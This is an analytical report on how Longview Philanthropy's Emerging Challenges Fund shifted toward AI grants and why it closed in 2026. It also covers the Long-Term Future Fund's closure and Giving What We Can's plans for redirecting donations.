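Some of this work continued earlier themes. Longview had supported capability testing since the ARC Evals grant, and the expert placements and US-Chinese talks resemble what Horizon and Pacific Forum did in 2024. But every theme on the 2025 list involved AI, and the ECF had by then become close to an AI fund. The list included pathogens only as something AI might help people misuse, and nuclear weapons, if at all, only through the talks on AI and arms control. Longview still described the fund as covering all three risks, and in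 its closing notice it counted grants on each of them over the fund's lifetime.

### Why the grants changed

The change of owner does little to explain the growth in AI grants. Longview's staff had selected the grants from the beginning, and AI's share had reached 59% while GWWC still ran the fund's communications. The December 2023 round came so soon after the handover that Longview had probably done much of the work on it beforehand.

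The first report by Giving What We Can (GWWC) on the fund gives one reason to think that ownership mattered somewhat. GWWC wrote that the fund had deliberately supported a range of causes and had tried to divide the money in a way that represented its future giving. Spending more than half of a year's money on a single piece of EU rule-making departed far from that plan, and GWWC might have objected, or at least felt obliged to explain the change. However, GWWC also wrote in the same report that the fund would concentrate on one cause if the opportunities there proved persistently more cost-effective, and Longview may have concluded that they had.

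The timing of EU lawmaking explains the 2024 grants much better than the change of ownership does. In August 2023 the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, and there was no Code to draft. A year later drafting was about to start, and money that arrived after it ended would have been useless for this purpose. Longview would have had the same reason to act quickly if GWWC had still owned the fund.

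Chance mattered too, because the fund made so few decisions. If we count the six EU grants as one decision and Horizon as an AI grant, two of the five decisions in 2024 were for AI, the same as two of the five grants in August 2023. On this count, the turn towards AI in 2024 came from the size of one opportunity. Chance is a less convincing explanation for 2025, when Longview made six grants and described all of them in terms of AI.

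Staffing may help explain that year. The fund drew on projects Longview's grantmakers were already investigating. In November 2025 Longview had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, and it mentioned none for biosecurity. The four fund managers named beside the closing notice were the chief executive, two nuclear specialists and one AI specialist. Grantmakers working this way will tend to find fewer biosecurity projects, even if nobody decides to neglect them. The size of the nuclear team makes the lack of a purely nuclear grant in 2025 harder to explain. However, Longview had a separate fund for nuclear work, which by then it listed among its private funds for large donors.

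The move from technical research to policy was less abrupt than it looks in the table, because ARC Evals' work was partly technical and partly governance. It ran technical tests, but Longview praised its "strong plan for contributing to AI governance", and the Longtermism Fund (2023) called its project "AI governance work" when announcing the grant. If that grant counts as governance, two-thirds of the AI money in August 2023 already went to governance. Even so, 2024 was unusual in having no grant for technical AI research.

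The fund's selection tests probably encouraged this. Longview kept the preference for legible projects and for recipients that benefit from having many donors. The donor test suits a group lobbying for regulation better than a laboratory, because officials may discount advice from a group with one wealthy backer, while a laboratory's results are equally valid whoever pays for them. The version of the fund page on Granted AI makes this point specifically about policy organisations. By 2025 Longview was applying the test loosely, acknowledging that grantees "often, though not always" passed it, and the fund made research grants again that year. Longview could also pay for AI research through its private Frontier AI Fund, so it had less need to use the public one for work that didn't benefit from having many small donors.

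## Why Longview closed the fund in 2026

Within eight months of reporting the 2025 grants, Longview decided to close the ECF. Its closing notice was online by 17 July 2026. Longview stopped taking new donations but promised a final grant round, which would include any donation already in progress that reached GWWC by 30 September. GWWC would contact people with recurring donations, and Longview planned to publish a final grant report later in the year. The notice was unchanged on 21 November, and neither the report nor any results from the final round had appeared by early December.

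### How many people gave

The notice's lifetime totals, more than 2,000 donors and more than $3.5 million in grants, are hard to reconcile with the previous year's figures. In November 2025, Longview Philanthropy reported "$1.5M contributed by 2,171 donors in 2025". If 2,171 people gave in that year alone, the lifetime count should be noticeably higher, because 295 people had already given by the end of 2022 and some of them must have stopped giving before 2025. It would be odd for Longview to understate the fund's totals in a closing notice.

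More likely, 2,171 was the number of people who had ever given, and only the $1.5 million was for 2025. The same post mentions the fund's "2,000+ individual donors" without giving a year. The $1.5 million can't be a lifetime figure, since the fund had granted $2.2 million by the end of 2024. Adding the two amounts gives $3.7 million, which fits the closing notice.

Both donor counts probably leave out many people who gave indirectly. Giving What We Can lists transfers totaling about $595,000 from its Risks and Resilience Fund to the ECF between March and October 2025. If Longview's $1.5 million includes those transfers, about 40% of the year's money came through that fund, and direct donors gave roughly $900,000.

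### Longview's explanation

Longview said it closed the fund because running "a public, cross-cause fund" well takes sustained time and attention, and Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors. In economics, someone's comparative advantage is the activity they give up the least to do. Even if Longview was good at running the ECF, it could have been right to stop if the same hours did more good when spent advising major donors.

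The difference in scale makes this plausible. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, and the ECF's contributions equalled about 3% of that. The money went to more than 50 projects, or very roughly $1 million each, while the ECF's six grants that year averaged $250,000 at most. If a small grant takes as long to investigate as a large one, Longview moved about a quarter as much money per hour on ECF grants as on its grants overall.

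But Longview could save less by closing the fund than that comparison suggests, because the ECF reused Longview's existing investigations. The extra work was choosing projects with a case the public could follow, writing public reports and dealing with GWWC. GWWC also planned to re-evaluate the ECF, which would have taken more of Longview's time. Longview has not published an estimate of the hours involved, so outsiders can't check whether they were out of proportion to $1.5 million a year.

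The fund's being "cross-cause" may have mattered as much as its being "public". Longview Philanthropy divides its grantmaking staff into an AI programme, with ten people in November 2026, and a nuclear programme, with four. The ECF belonged to neither and drew its managers from both. Running it meant comparing AI grants with nuclear ones, which a fund devoted to a single risk doesn't require. Longview also kept its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and Giving What We Can's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* was still inviting ordinary donors to give to it in September 2026. So Longview closed the fund that needed the most coordination but kept another that was open to small donations.

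Longview did not say whether it had considered narrowing the ECF to AI or handing it to another organisation, as GWWC had done in 2023. Narrowing it would have changed little by 2025. A second handover would have been harder to justify than the first, because without Longview's research the fund would have had little to pass on besides its name and its list of donors.

Longview prioritized major donors before it closed the fund. A profile of Longview on Giving What We Can's website at the time described helping major donors as "the source of most of their impact".

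### The private alternative

Longview's largest clients had their own private fund for AI. According to a June 2026 version of Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Those grants total about three times what the ECF granted in four years. They funded research, engineering, communications, advocacy and recruiting people into the field. Longview later removed both dollar amounts from the page.

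Longview offers donors giving more than $100,000 access to the Frontier AI Fund and to a similar fund for research on whether AI systems could be sentient. It sends reports on these funds directly to donors instead of publishing them, so that it can back riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. Longview had less freedom with the ECF, because the reasons for its grants had to be easy to understand.

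Longview says public reporting limited what it could fund, which bears on Nuño Sempere's suspicion that a legibility test would exclude the best opportunities. That doesn't prove the excluded projects were better, and outsiders can't compare the two funds' results while one fund's reports are confidential. But Longview had less reason to keep working within that limit for $1.5 million when it had $20 million that wasn't subject to it.

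The best argument against closing is that a fund with many donors can help grantees show their independence from industry. Grantees may increasingly need to do this. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, reported strong interest among funders in how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. A group that lobbies for tighter regulation of those companies may not want to depend on their employees' money. Private funds for rich donors cannot easily solve that problem, and Longview did not mention it in the closing notice.

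The same new money also strengthens Longview's case, because newly rich donors are the people it advises. At $1.5 million a year, the ECF was probably too small for the loss of independent money to outweigh this.

### The appeal of November 2025

Longview changed course abruptly. On 19 November 2025 it was still asking the public to give to the ECF and said it would pass further donations to organisations it would investigate in 2026. It advertised that its grantmakers could act on urgent opportunities within days. Both of its grantmaking teams had just expanded, and Longview expected to grow further.

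The fund was not obviously failing, either. Contributions in 2025 had already exceeded the $1.3 million that Longview granted from it in 2024 before the end-of-year giving season began. Longview has not published figures for donations after the appeal, so the response may have been poor, but there is no sign of this in the notice.

The growth of Longview's private business is a better explanation. As that business expanded, an hour of staff time could achieve more there, so spending it on the ECF made less sense even if the fund did as well as before. This would also explain why Longview closed the fund while hiring. It doesn't explain why Longview failed to see the problem in November, when it already knew that it had directed more than $50 million that year and had a private AI fund many times larger than the ECF.

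People who donated in response to the appeal should still get most of what Longview offered them, because Longview is granting the remaining money. They had less reason to expect that the fund would close before another annual report came out.

### The Long-Term Future Fund closes too

The LTFF, the obvious alternative to the ECF, lasted only a few weeks longer. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were stepping back and closing it. It was much larger than the ECF, having made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, according to EA Funds.

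Parikh's reasons partly resembled Longview's. He and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable, and other funders had moved into AI safety since 2017. But he also said that some of the LTFF grants he found most exciting, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. He had begun to limit which grants he would consider.

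The managers decided to give about $2.8 million of the remaining balance to existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Much of this would go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow. The other roughly $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as a starting grant.

EA Funds gave the LTFF's successor a new name because its team was new. Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he did not want their replacements to inherit a reputation they had not earned. Longview, by contrast, had renamed the Longtermism Fund in 2023 while the same people kept choosing the grants.

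The Transformative AI Fund takes donations of any size, but it is a poor substitute for the ECF. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes early-stage grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and new projects, whereas the ECF favoured established organisations. EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little and a few to succeed spectacularly. The new fund also excludes work on pandemics and nuclear weapons unless it involves AI. It does have a full-time manager, Lowe Lundin, and plans to report to donors quarterly, which is more often than the ECF ever did. The reports will explain representative grants, and the first is planned before the end of 2026.

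### What GWWC could still recommend

In its closing notice, Longview suggested that donors turn to the Risks and Resilience Fund, though it acknowledged that it had not evaluated that fund in depth. As a point in the fund's favour, Longview mentioned that some of its money had gone to the ECF. But by the end of August, the fund's usual recipients, the ECF and the LTFF, were both closing.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) set out its response in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It removed the ECF from its donation platform and decided that it could not vouch for a successor with a different team on the basis of its 2023 evaluation of the LTFF. GWWC had hoped to evaluate several grantmakers in 2026, but of the eight it approached, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. It aimed to have results by December. The evaluation was still under way in early November,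 and no results had appeared by early December.

A favourable result would restore one recommendation but do little to diversify GWWC's advice. The nuclear fund's two managers, Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel, also helped manage the ECF, so donors would again be relying on Longview's judgement. There does seem to be good use for the money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that a consortium of funders Longview helped found received nearly 500 applications in its first round. The consortium found more than $68 million worth of promising proposals and awarded $5.4 million. This is stronger evidence of a funding gap than a low acceptance rate alone, because the $68 million covers only proposals the funders considered promising.

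Donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund that GWWC received before October 2026 go to the final rounds of the ECF and the LTFF. GWWC will probably give a share of the donations it received from October to December to the nuclear fund if the evaluation goes well. It does not expect to give the whole amount, since many of its donors worry more about other risks. It will hold whatever it doesn't give to the nuclear fund until it has finished a larger set of evaluations in early 2027. It expects to resume quarterly payments in the second quarter of that year.

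GWWC defends the delay by arguing that a later, better-informed grant is worth more than a quick one. This argument is reasonable for a wait of a few months, but less so for AI grants, because a missed chance to influence a new law may not come again.

Donors who don't want to wait can use GWWC's platform to give to the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. GWWC lists all three as promising but recommends none of them yet. In *Transformative AI Fund*, GWWC counts it in that fund's favour that the LTFF's managers gave it roughly $1 million they could have distributed themselves. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the new fund, most likely in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.

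If none of the candidates is good enough, GWWC plans to have its own researchers choose the grants, with advice from a range of experts.
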